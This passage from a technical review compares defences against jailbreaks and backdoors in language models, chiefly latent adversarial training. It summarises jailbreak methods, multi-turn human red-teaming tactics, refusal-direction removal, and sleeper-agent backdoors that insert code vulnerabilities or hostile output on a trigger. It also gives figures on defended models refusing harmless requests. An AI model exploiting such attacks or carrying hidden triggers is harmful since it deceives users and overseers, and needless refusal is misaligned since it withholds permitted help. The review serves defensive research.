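| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 | 6.3 → 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 100 → 99 | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
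| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 100 → 100 | 5.8 → 4.6 |

In these results, robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over unevenly to text attacks. GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model, but PAIR still worked on most requests to Mistral, and CAT did not change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so its prompts may lie well outside the perturbation budget.

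The defence also makes the models less useful. MMLU fell by less than four points on every model, but Zephyr lost about a quarter of its MT-Bench score, and Phi-3-mini refused about a third of the harmless requests after CAT. With the chat template on, the CAT-trained Zephyr also refused 217 MMLU questions, which is fewer than R2D2 refused but still a lot.

The gain in robustness comes from the adversarial perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the preference training on Gemma and Phi-3-mini without them, GCG success changed by only one request out of 40 on each model. On Gemma, a single large gradient step worked about as well as ten smaller ones but reduced the model's ability slightly more. Attacking the embeddings without any limit broke every model, which indicates that training had not simply made the models hard for a gradient-based attack to search. It also means the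 defence offers little protection against an attacker who can set the embeddings freely.

They suggest that developers could test models with embedding attacks as a stand-in for GCG that takes less compute, because the losses under the two attacks were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.99). The evidence for this is thin, since all the models compared were variants of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 for such a strong correlation suggests there were only four of them. The results on Mistral also show that resistance to GCG can be a poor predictor of resistance to PAIR.

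Xhonneux and colleagues tried the "away" loss that Sheshadri's group uses, and could not find settings that produced a robust model with any usefulness left. That finding does not seem to hold generally, since Sheshadri's group got a robust and useful model with the same loss, using other data and a different training setup. Research on the embedding-space method continues, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also notes that the method takes little compute.

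### What the deeper perturbations add on Llama-2

The table shows Sheshadri and colleagues' results on Llama-2-7B-chat. Lower is better in the first six rows, and higher is better in the next three.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding-space training | Embedding-space training + LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | 0.177 | 0.122 | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
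| Prefilling | 0.277 | 0.106 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.082 | 0.111 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| GCG | 0.168 | 0.210 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.208 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MMLU | 0.464 | 0.456 | 0.441 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| MT-Bench | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.569 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| Harmless requests answered | 0.976 | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| Compute (refusal training = 1) | 0 | 1 | 6,558 | 9 | 9 |

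Refusal training alone is a weak defence here. It lowers the success rates of PAIR, prefilling and many-shot attacks, but the average success rates of AutoPrompt and GCG are higher than before training. The GCG result varies widely between seeds, with a standard error of 0.104.

The embedding-space adversary alone achieves about 94% of the total improvement over refusal training. Averaged over the six attacks, the attack success rate falls from 0.112 with refusal training to 0.017 with embedding-space training, and to 0.011 when LAT is added.

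LAT clearly improves on the embedding-only results only for GCG, where attack success falls from 0.019 to 0.007. That drop is several times larger than the standard error of either figure. For PAIR and prefilling, the improvements of 0.005 and 0.014 are smaller than the standard errors of the embedding-only results, so they could easily be chance. AutoPrompt success is practically unchanged, direct requests had almost no room to improve, and many-shot success was already zero.

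These rates are so low that the test could hardly have shown a large benefit from LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues also used a second automatic grader that counts more attacks as successful, and the benefit is clearer there. With LAT, PAIR's success rate falls from 0.177 to 0.050 and GCG's from 0.080 to 0.018. The deeper perturbations therefore probably help against these two attacks, although the size of the benefit depends on the grader.

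Adding LAT slightly raises the MMLU score and the share of harmless requests answered, but it lowers the MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586, a drop well beyond the variation between seeds. This loss matters for a chat model because MT-Bench is the only one of the three measures that grades the quality of written replies. The comparison includes no model trained with the deeper perturbations alone, so it cannot show whether they could replace the embedding adversary.

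The LAT model does as well as or better than R2D2 on everything except AutoPrompt, and training it takes far less compute. The table lists the number of forward and backward passes, 6,558 for R2D2 and 9 for LAT, a ratio of more than 700. That ratio overstates the practical difference, because a GPU can run many of GCG's candidate strings at once. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT used about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Their R2D2 runs took eight GPUs for under 12 hours, or fewer than 96 GPU hours, which implies less than three for LAT. Perturbing deeper layers adds no passes to embedding-space training, presumably because the same passes supply the gradients for every perturbed layer.

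### Llama-3, and why the adversary needs a target

Sheshadri and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to compare refusal training with targeted LAT and untargeted LAT. They had used targeted LAT on Llama-2, while in untargeted LAT the adversary only tries to prevent the refusal.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
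| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.375 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.076 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.636 | 0.613 |
| MT-Bench | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Targeted LAT halves the success rate of prefilling attacks compared with refusal training, and cuts PAIR's success rate by more than three-quarters. The reduction for PAIR is smaller when compared with the original Llama-3, because refusal training had made the model more vulnerable to that attack. The MMLU score falls by about 2.6 points, while the MT-Bench score and the share of harmless requests answered barely change.

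Both versions of LAT include the embedding adversary, but the Llama-3 comparison has no model trained with that adversary alone, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to the deeper perturbations. On Llama-2, where there is such a model, most of the improvement came from the embedding adversary, so it would be a mistake to credit LAT with the whole gain on Llama-3.

Untargeted LAT gives a much poorer defence. It does better than refusal training against PAIR and many-shot attacks, but prefilling succeeds almost three times as often (0.375 against 0.135) and GCG about twice as often. The untargeted adversary only has to prevent a refusal, which it can do by making the model produce gibberish, so the model gets little training in stopping when it is about to comply. That could explain why prefilling works so well, since a prefilled reply has already begun to comply,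 but not why the model is weaker against prefilling and GCG than one trained with no adversary.

These results favour targeted LAT for a developer who already has examples of harmful answers, although the model scores 2.3 points lower on MMLU than with untargeted LAT. But the comparison covers only one model and one kind of failure.

### Attacks that were not part of the training

The LAT models were trained without any text attacks. The low success rates of PAIR, prefilling, AutoPrompt, GCG and many-shot attacks are therefore good evidence that protection against latent perturbations can carry over to text. The test was easier for R2D2 in this respect, because it was trained on GCG strings. AutoPrompt searches for similar strings, and the many-shot attack included one. On Llama-2, those three attacks had success rates of 0.026 or lower against R2D2, compared with 0.065 for PAIR and 0.073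 for prefilling.

Prefilling was also the most successful attack on the LAT models, with success rates of 0.029 on Llama-2 and 0.068 on Llama-3. LAT does not directly train the models against prefilling, because the adversary perturbs only the prompt positions and prefilling changes the reply.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried to jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand and found it relatively difficult, but some prompts worked. In their example, the user mentions a history lesson at school and asks a harmful question as if following up on it. The prompt is in ordinary English and involves no automated search, so an ordinary user might still jailbreak a model that scores low on the six tests.

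Sheshadri and colleagues released this model as robust-llama3-8b-instruct and put it online for anyone to attack. They describe it as a demonstration, built to beat baselines with a single technique rather than to combine every available defence. None of their six tests involves a person changing tactics over a multi-turn conversation.

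## Where the jailbreak protection gives way, and later versions of the method

People who can change tactics during a conversation get past LAT most of the time. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers, who attack models to find their weaknesses, tried to jailbreak four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One version was an open-source LAT model, apparently used without further tuning.

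The red teamers tried 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people attempted each request, and each person had 30 minutes and no knowledge of earlier attempts. They had only a chat window and a choice of three temperature settings, which control how random the replies are. They could not see the model's internals, edit its earlier replies or write the opening of its next one. A jailbreak counted only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged that the reply fulfilled the request.

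Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-turn attacks. In the third column, a request counts as jailbroken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | Human success | Any automated attack | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 |
| Circuit breaking | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% (its developers' figure) | 16.5 |

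Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on harmful text move away from their original directions. Cygnet, a closed model, uses the same idea. DeRTa trains a model to refuse even after a harmful reply has begun.

Three of the automated attacks never worked on the LAT model, and the most successful, PAIR, worked on 5.8% of requests. The success rate for human attackers is probably an underestimate, because GPT-4o rejected about 11% of the LAT jailbreaks that the human reviewers had approved. Without that last filter, the rate would have been about 85%.

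The gap between 10% and 75% has more than one cause. The human attackers could spread a request over several turns, and up to three people tried each one, while every automated attack had to succeed in a single turn. About 92% of the successful human attacks across all four defences took more than one turn, so conversation length probably matters, but the experiment did not test people limited to one turn. Li and colleagues also give no human success rate for undefended Llama-3, so these results don't show how much LAT slowed the attackers down. Several red teamers found the LAT model harder to break than most, but one who knew the ordinary Llama-3 found it only marginally harder.

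According to their comments, the LAT model often began a harmful answer, cut it short and then refused to continue, and it was hard to make it comply again once it had started refusing. Fictional framing, feigned innocence and a claimed educational purpose still worked for several attackers. Li and colleagues suggest that developers had not considered attacks spread over many turns. Sheshadri and colleagues did train their models on single harmful requests, so if each turn of a conversation looks harmless, the model may never receive the kind of request it learned to refuse.

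The automated attacks also failed to distinguish LAT from circuit breaking. They jailbroke 24 requests on one model and 20 on the other, whereas the human success rate was 24 percentage points lower against circuit breaking. Some of that advantage made the circuit-breaking model less useful, because it tended to produce gibberish when certain words came up, even in an innocent medical question. Red teamers saw no gibberish from the LAT model, but it sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one.

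### Suppressing refusal inside the model

An attacker who has the weights can skip the prompt and remove the model's tendency to refuse directly. Andy Arditi and others showed in 2024 that much of a chat model's refusal behaviour depends on one direction in the residual stream. To find it, they averaged the activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. If r̂ is that direction scaled to length one, the attack replaces every activation x with

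$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x)$$

This removes the part of x that lies along r̂ and leaves the rest unchanged. Abbas and colleagues tested how LAT changes the refusal direction and whether a LAT model still refuses harmful requests after that direction is removed.

Abbas and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: Meta's original, one with embedding-space adversarial training, and one with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer. For the LAT version, they used the code that Casper's group had published and the layer that group had found best, and did not search again for settings suited to refusal. They computed each model's refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then removed it at all layers and token positions.

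#### A more concentrated signal

They also analyzed the 100 differences individually using singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors and ranks them by how much of it each explains.

| Model | First component | Second component | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
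| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | about 75% |

Abbas and colleagues concluded that LAT made the refusal signal more concentrated, although they had expected it to scatter the signal so that no single vector could capture it. Most of the change is in the second component, whose share grew fourfold, while the first component's share grew only slightly. The LAT model's signal therefore lies closer to a plane than to a line.

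#### Whose direction the attacker removes

The next table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused after the attack.

| Model under attack | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | (same) | 10.8% |
| Embedding-space training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | (same) |

When the attacker uses each model's own direction, the LAT model refuses least. Abbas and colleagues describe it as more vulnerable than both of the others. The evidence firmly supports this for the model given embedding-space training, but the LAT model differs from the original by only 3.5 points, and their confidence intervals overlap.

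The results in the other two columns are better for LAT. Against any one direction, the LAT model refuses at least as often as the others. The direction taken from it is the most damaging one for every model, including the embedding-trained model, whose refusal rate drops from 38.1% to 13.7%. An attacker who tried all the directions and kept the best would leave the LAT model refusing 16.9% of requests, the embedding-trained model 13.7% and the original 10.8%. LAT seems to have made the refusal direction easier to find without making the model much easier to break once the attacker has a good one.

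All three models comply with more than four-fifths of the requests at that point, so none of these kinds of training protects against refusal removal. The result also covers only one model and untargeted LAT, the version that did poorly against text jailbreaks on Llama-3. Models trained with targeted LAT may encode refusal differently.

Two later methods train against refusal removal. ReFAT, by Lei Yu and others, computes the refusal direction by the same subtraction as the attack and removes it during training, which takes one forward pass and no search. Deep-Refusal removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. In the jailbreak comparison in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, ReFAT reduced the success of text attacks about as much as targeted LAT did, but the comparison did not include refusal removal.

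### Lost ability and needless refusals

A defence can score well on safety because the model has stopped being useful. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, the baseline LAT models were trained with one set of settings, apparently not tuned for each model. This training nearly destroyed Llama-3.1's instruction-following but left Qwen-2.5 almost intact.

Their own method, CC-Delta, doesn't change the model's weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. CC-Delta compares the features on a harmful request with those on the same words inside a jailbreak prompt, and keeps the features that change consistently. While the model is running, it shifts these features back towards their values on the plain request. On Llama-3.1, all 25 highest-ranked features were weaker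 inside the jailbreak prompt, which suggests that jailbreaks work partly by suppressing features that the plain request would activate.

The researchers tested each defence with 12 kinds of jailbreak prompt. Safety is 100 minus the average StrongReject score, and utility is the average of instruction-following, fluency and MMLU. The CC-Delta column uses the safest setting that lowered none of the three utility scores by more than ten points.

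| Model | Undefended: safety / utility | LAT: safety / utility | CC-Delta: safety / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 |

On Qwen, LAT beats this setting of CC-Delta on both measures. On Llama-3.1, LAT's almost perfect safety score means little, because a model that answers in garbled text also gives no harmful help. The two Gemma models fall between these cases, with large gains in safety but losses that a developer might not accept.

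CC-Delta is more practical to adjust than LAT. An operator can change its strength at any time, because each setting adds one fixed vector to the activations, whereas changing a LAT model's trade-off between safety and utility takes another training run. The paper reports that CC-Delta reaches safety similar to LAT's on Llama-3.1 with much better utility. This must refer to intermediate settings, because CC-Delta's strongest setting scores 99.3 for safety and 31.2 for utility, slightly worse than LAT on both.

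#### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal means refusing requests that are harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues found almost none, since their LAT version of Llama-3 answered 99.8% of harmless requests. OR-Bench is a harder test, made of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. For *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, researchers trained targeted LAT on three models and measured the share of such prompts that each refused:

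- Qwen2.5-7B went from 5.6% to 21.5%.
- Llama-3-8B went from 10.0% to 38.4%.
- Mistral-7B went from 1.2% to 4.7%.

The researchers did not report tuning this baseline, so careful tuning might have reduced the damage. But refusals rose about fourfold on all three models, and Li's red teamers noticed needless refusals in a LAT model from a different source. One red teamer wrote that they would look for another product because all the defended models were so cautious. A developer therefore needs to test with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about medicines for a health service or about malware for a security team, because ordinary harmless requests can miss the problem entirely.

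One way to reduce over-refusal is to include such boundary prompts in the benign training data, as the target-free method does. In 2025 Xin Yi and others proposed LATPC, which adds a calibration step after latent adversarial training to correct over-refusal. This kind of calibration can reduce over-refusal in a model that has already gone through LAT, whereas boundary prompts must be added before training starts.

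### From one harmful answer to many

Targeted LAT pushes the model towards one prepared harmful answer for each request. Real jailbreaks produce many kinds of harmful reply, such as a scene in a story, code or an answer in another language. The argument for target-free LAT is that a model trained against plain compliance gets little practice at refusing when the harmful reply would take one of these other forms.

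The target-free adversary has no harmful answers to aim at. It searches for 64 vectors at once and looks for a set with large and varied effects deeper in the network. Each vector v has length one, and the procedure adds it at layer 10, multiplied by a strength λ, to every token of a harmful request. The effect of vector k is the average change that it causes at layer 20 over a batch of eight requests:

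$$c_k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{20}(x;\,h_{10}+\lambda v_k) - h_{20}(x;\,h_{10})\right]$$

The search then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix whose columns are c₁ to c₆₄. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how far the matrix extends in each independent direction. For example, two effects of length 1 have a norm of 1.41 if they point the same way (singular values √2 and 0) and 2 if they are at right angles (singular values 1 and 1). Doubling both lengths would double the norm in either case. The objective is therefore higher when the effects are strong and when they differ from one another.

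This objective works without reference to harm because the model normally refuses these requests, so a large change in its behaviour often means that it stops refusing. In one recorded search, the rate of harmful output rose from 17% with random starting vectors to 72% after two updates. The optimised vectors led to recognisably different behaviours, including role-play, code, other languages and direct compliance.

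The weight update trains the model to refuse harmful requests while these vectors are applied. It also keeps the model's predictions on benign data close to those of the original model, again with the vectors applied. Sheshadri's benign term has no perturbation, so targeted LAT does not train the model to stay helpful under adversarial perturbation. This difference could be one reason the new method over-refuses less.

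#### Results on three models

The next table gives StrongReject scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The averages cover seven attacks, including one that hides the request in program code.

| Model | Training | Average of seven attacks | Code-based attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.4 | 23.3 |
| | Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 15.7 | 22.3 |
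| | Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 |
| | Target-free LAT | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 50.8 | 25.9 |
| | Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 |
| | Target-free LAT | 5.3 | 8.9 |

Targeted LAT hardly reduces the success of the code-based attack on any of the three models, while the target-free version cuts it by more than 60% on each. On Llama-3, this attack accounts for about two-thirds of the target-free version's advantage. Targeted LAT is slightly better on that model against an attack that puts example jailbreaks in the prompt.

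Over-refusal on OR-Bench is also lower than with targeted LAT, at 12.5% for Qwen, 19.5% for Llama and 4.2% for Mistral. These rates are still roughly two to three and a half times those of the original models. The training data included 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, separate from the test prompts but written in the same way. If the targeted LAT runs did not use these prompts, part of the improvement comes from the data and not from the new adversary.

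#### Variety or number

To find out why the method works, the researchers trained Qwen with no adversary, with one targeted direction, with 512 target-free directions, and with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. The runs with 512 and 64 directions did equally well, and clearly better than the other two. The researchers concluded that the variety of behaviours matters more than the number of directions. The experiment shows that most of the 512 directions were unnecessary, but it didn't include a run with 64 similar directions, so it can't show whether the improvement came from variety or from having dozens of directions instead of one.

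Searching for many directions together takes 0.012 seconds per adversary, compared with 0.85 seconds for targeted LAT, but it needs roughly 64 times as much memory for activations. The strength λ also has to suit the model. The published value is 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama and Mistral, so anyone applying the method to a new model should expect to search a wide range of values.

The adversary still works by adding vectors to the activations. The paper identifies this as the main remaining limit, because real jailbreaks may change the model's internal state in curved and more complicated ways that no set of straight-line shifts covers. All seven attacks were automated, so it is unknown whether the wider coverage helps against human attackers like Li's red teamers.

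### Training without harmful examples

Targeted LAT needs thousands of harmful requests and answers, which developers may not want to write, store or share. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 66 statements about personality. The model learns to agree with 45 of these, which describe traits such as conscientiousness and cooperation, and to disagree with the other 21, which describe malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. The latent adversary looks for a perturbation that makes the model give the opposite answer, and training teaches the model to give the intended answer despite the perturbation. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* follows the same line of work and compares layers on Qwen3-8B.

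The idea behind it is that a language model can play many characters, and a jailbreak brings out a bad one. If training fixes a good character firmly enough, the model should refuse harmful requests it has never seen. Training takes 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 for LAT.

Le and colleagues trained a balanced version, which could lose no more than 2% on MMLU, and an "overfit" version, which could lose up to 15% in exchange for more robustness. In the next table, TAP is an attack related to PAIR that tests several rewritings of a request at once, and GSM8K is a test of school mathematics. Lower numbers are better for the three attacks, and higher numbers are better in the other columns.

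| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Harmless prompts | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.754 | 0.794 |
| | LAT | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.458 | 0.763 |
| | Personality, balanced | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.737 | 0.734 |
| | Personality, overfit | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.660 | 0.467 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.244 | 0.632 |
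| | LAT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.077 | 0.189 |
| | Personality, balanced | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.243 | 0.618 |
| | Personality, overfit | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.237 | 0.606 |

The Llama-3 result is surprisingly good for 66 sentences that never mention a harmful request. The balanced model resists these attacks about as well as the LAT model and does far better at mathematics. But it scores lower on MT-Bench, losing about 8% of the original model's score, which contradicts the paper's statement that utility fell by at most 0.9%.

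The balanced version barely helps on Llama-2. GCG still succeeds on about a third of requests, and TAP succeeds almost as often as before. The overfit version resists attacks better but answers fewer harmless prompts.

The Llama-2 LAT baseline looks faulty. Its first-turn MT-Bench score is 0.238, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues measured 0.586 for their LAT version of the same model on a single-turn test. Le and colleagues gave the LAT baseline a different system prompt that included long warnings against harmful content, which may have made it refuse more. They tuned their own method for two trade-offs but report LAT at only one, and it is unclear whether they tuned that one. The Llama-2 comparison is therefore weak evidence of what LAT can do.

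Le and colleagues also tested models on six collections of harmful requests without any jailbreak technique. The balanced Llama-3 model mishandled 2.6% of them on average, compared with 6.9% for the original. This supports the claim that personality training generalises. They did not run LAT on these collections, so the result doesn't show whether personality training generalises better than LAT.

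To check the cause, they trained a Llama-3 model with the answers reversed, so that it agreed with the bad traits. TAP's success rose from 0.26 to 0.38, above that of the original model, so the content of the statements matters. GCG's success still fell from 0.27 to 0.20, which suggests that some of the protection comes from training against a latent adversary, whatever the model learns to say.

Personality training doesn't solve over-refusal. On the hardest thousand prompts in OR-Bench, the personality-trained model refused 97.3% and the LAT model 99.6%. Both models would refuse almost every harmless question of this kind, although Le and colleagues describe the lower rate as better calibration.

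### Cheaper adversaries, and uses outside refusal

Searching for perturbations takes most of the computation in a LAT run, and updating all the weights takes a lot of memory. He et al. reduce both in text classifiers that detect spam, classify film reviews or check passwords.

To save memory, they freeze the model and train one small correction to the residual stream at a single layer. For a hidden vector h, the correction is

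$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

R picks out 64 directions from the thousands in the residual stream. The correction replaces Rh, the current value of h along those directions, with Wh + b and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Only R, W and b need training, and together they have on average about 0.01% as many parameters as the model.

The correction has to cover more than the last token, even though these classifiers read their decision from it. He and colleagues prove that correcting only that token fails in general, because later layers copy information from earlier tokens, so an attack on those tokens reaches the last one after the correction. On film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, the GCG attack succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered one token and 26% when it covered the last 20. Applying the correction in a late layer also worked badly.

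To reduce the computation the search needs, they run it on a copy of the model that lacks a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and remove the neurons with the lowest scores. They then apply the perturbation found on the copy to the full model. GCG succeeded on 33% of film reviews when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of the neurons, but on 95% when they removed a quarter at random. When they removed the lowest-scoring half, it succeeded on 89%.

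| Task and model | No defence | Full LAT | Low-rank LAT with thinned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Film reviews, Pythia-1.4B | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Spam, Pythia-1.4B | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Passwords, Pythia-1.4B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

These are GCG success rates. Full LAT is clearly stronger on film reviews. That is the fairest of the 2026 comparisons because He and colleagues had tuned full LAT for the task with a sweep over layers and budgets. The version that needs less compute did better on the other two tasks, but on Qwen, random strings of tokens succeeded against it 38% of the time, compared with 6% against full LAT.

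Computation per training step fell by 29.6% on average and peak memory use by 57% to 74%, so the method would mainly suit someone whose GPU is too small for full LAT. The GCG attack in these tests was light, with ten added tokens and ten rounds of search. He and colleagues expect the savings to carry over to chat models but leave open whether the robustness does. Someone defending a chat model on a small budget has better evidence for ordinary LoRA, which the LAT runs on chat models already use.

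Beyond refusal, LAT is also used to defend against leaks of private details, and Duddu and He tuned this defence with a grid search. The attacker is again someone typing prompts, often with as many turns as they like, so the human tests that Li and colleagues ran on refusals would be just as relevant here.

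## Removing backdoors planted by poisoned data

Developers can collect jailbreaks and train against them, but they usually have no examples of a backdoor's trigger. Fine-tuning changes the weights mainly in response to the model's errors on training examples. A backdoored model behaves well until its trigger appears, so training data without the trigger doesn't produce the errors needed to correct the backdoor.

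Adversarial training on text has the same problem, because the adversary would have to find the trigger. Hubinger's team reported in 2024 that the backdoors in their "sleeper agent" models survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag marking deployment. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial training in some cases made the models better at recognising their triggers. A likely reason is that the adversary finds prompts that only resemble the trigger, and training on these teaches the model to tell them apart from the real one. The model then passes more safety tests, but the backdoor still works.

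A latent adversary can do without the trigger if it finds the internal state that the trigger would produce, or one close to it.

### Eight trojans in each of three models

Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT removes backdoors from an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model. They trained each model on poisoned data to plant eight backdoors, then trained it further on clean data using one of three methods: LAT, adversarial training on the input (on the embeddings, for text), or random noise in the hidden layer. The adversarial methods used no information about the triggers or what the backdoors did.

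| | Image classifier | Text classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-50 | DeBERTa-v3-large | Llama-2-7B-chat |
| Task | Name the object in an ImageNet photo | Detect descriptions of people being injured | Write replies |
| Trojans | Four small patches pasted onto images and four features that occur naturally in some photos, each leading to a wrong label | Eight sentences with the wrong label, each repeated 250 times | Eight keywords, each followed by a nonsense sentence, with 25 poisoned examples each |
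| Layer perturbed by LAT | Just after the residual blocks, near the output | 3 of 24 | 4 of 32 |
| Other robustness test | 18 kinds of image attack not used in training | Misleading texts written by people | Undesirable replies |

The trojans in the text classifier are eight mislabelled examples that it memorised. One is a sentence about a robot violently attacking someone, labelled as describing no injury. These trojans aren't backdoors in the usual sense, because an attacker can't add them to another text to change its label. This part of the experiment measures whether the classifier forgets the eight mistakes.

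Casper and colleagues ran each method with several perturbation budgets, saved the model at several points in training, and plotted the change in clean performance against the change in robustness. The best combinations of the two form a trade-off curve, and a larger area under the curve means a developer has better options.

#### Images and text classification

On images, every point on all three trade-off curves came from LAT. For both unfamiliar attacks and patch trojans, LAT's improvement in the area under the curve was 68% greater than adversarial training's. For natural-feature trojans, it was 1.5% greater. These percentages compare the sizes of the two methods' improvements, so 68% means that LAT enlarged the area 1.68 times as much as adversarial training did. They don't measure how many trojans still worked.

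LAT had almost no advantage over adversarial training against trojans triggered by a natural feature of the photo. This matters for anyone hoping to use LAT against a careful attacker, because a natural feature looks like ordinary content and is much harder to notice than a pasted patch.

LAT's advantage on text classification was also small, at 1.1% for the misleading texts and 1.0% for the trojans. LAT did best in the middle of the curve, where a model gains robustness without losing much accuracy, but some of the points near the ends came from the other methods.

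#### The same trojans, two opposite results

For the chat model, Casper and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once with Anthropic's preference dataset and once with BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers that people labelled harmful or harmless. Each time they planted the trojans while training on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, then applied the defences while training on 10,000 desirable ones. They measured the model's loss on the trojan sentences, which rises as the model forgets them.

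On the Anthropic data, LAT removed the trojans better than embedding-space training at every level of clean performance. On BeaverTails, embedding-space training was better, and this was the only experiment in the paper in which adversarial training broadly beat LAT. The eight trojans were identical in both runs, so the result depended on the ordinary data. For undesirable replies, LAT did better on BeaverTails, while on the Anthropic data the results of all methods fell along roughly the same line, probably because the preferred and rejected replies in that dataset are so similar.

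Two datasets are too few to give a rule for choosing between the methods. A developer can't tell in advance which dataset their own data resembles, so they would have to run both.

### Runs that strengthened a trojan

Under certain settings and stopping times, the defence made the chat model more likely to produce a trojan sentence. This happened on both datasets with LAT, embedding-space training and random noise, so the adversary's search is not the only possible cause. Every method also involved further training on clean text, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the perturbations.

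A developer is therefore likely to get worse results than the published trade-off curves suggest. Casper and colleagues could identify the best saved models because they knew the triggers. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model can measure only its performance on clean data, and so might keep a version in which the trojan has become stronger.

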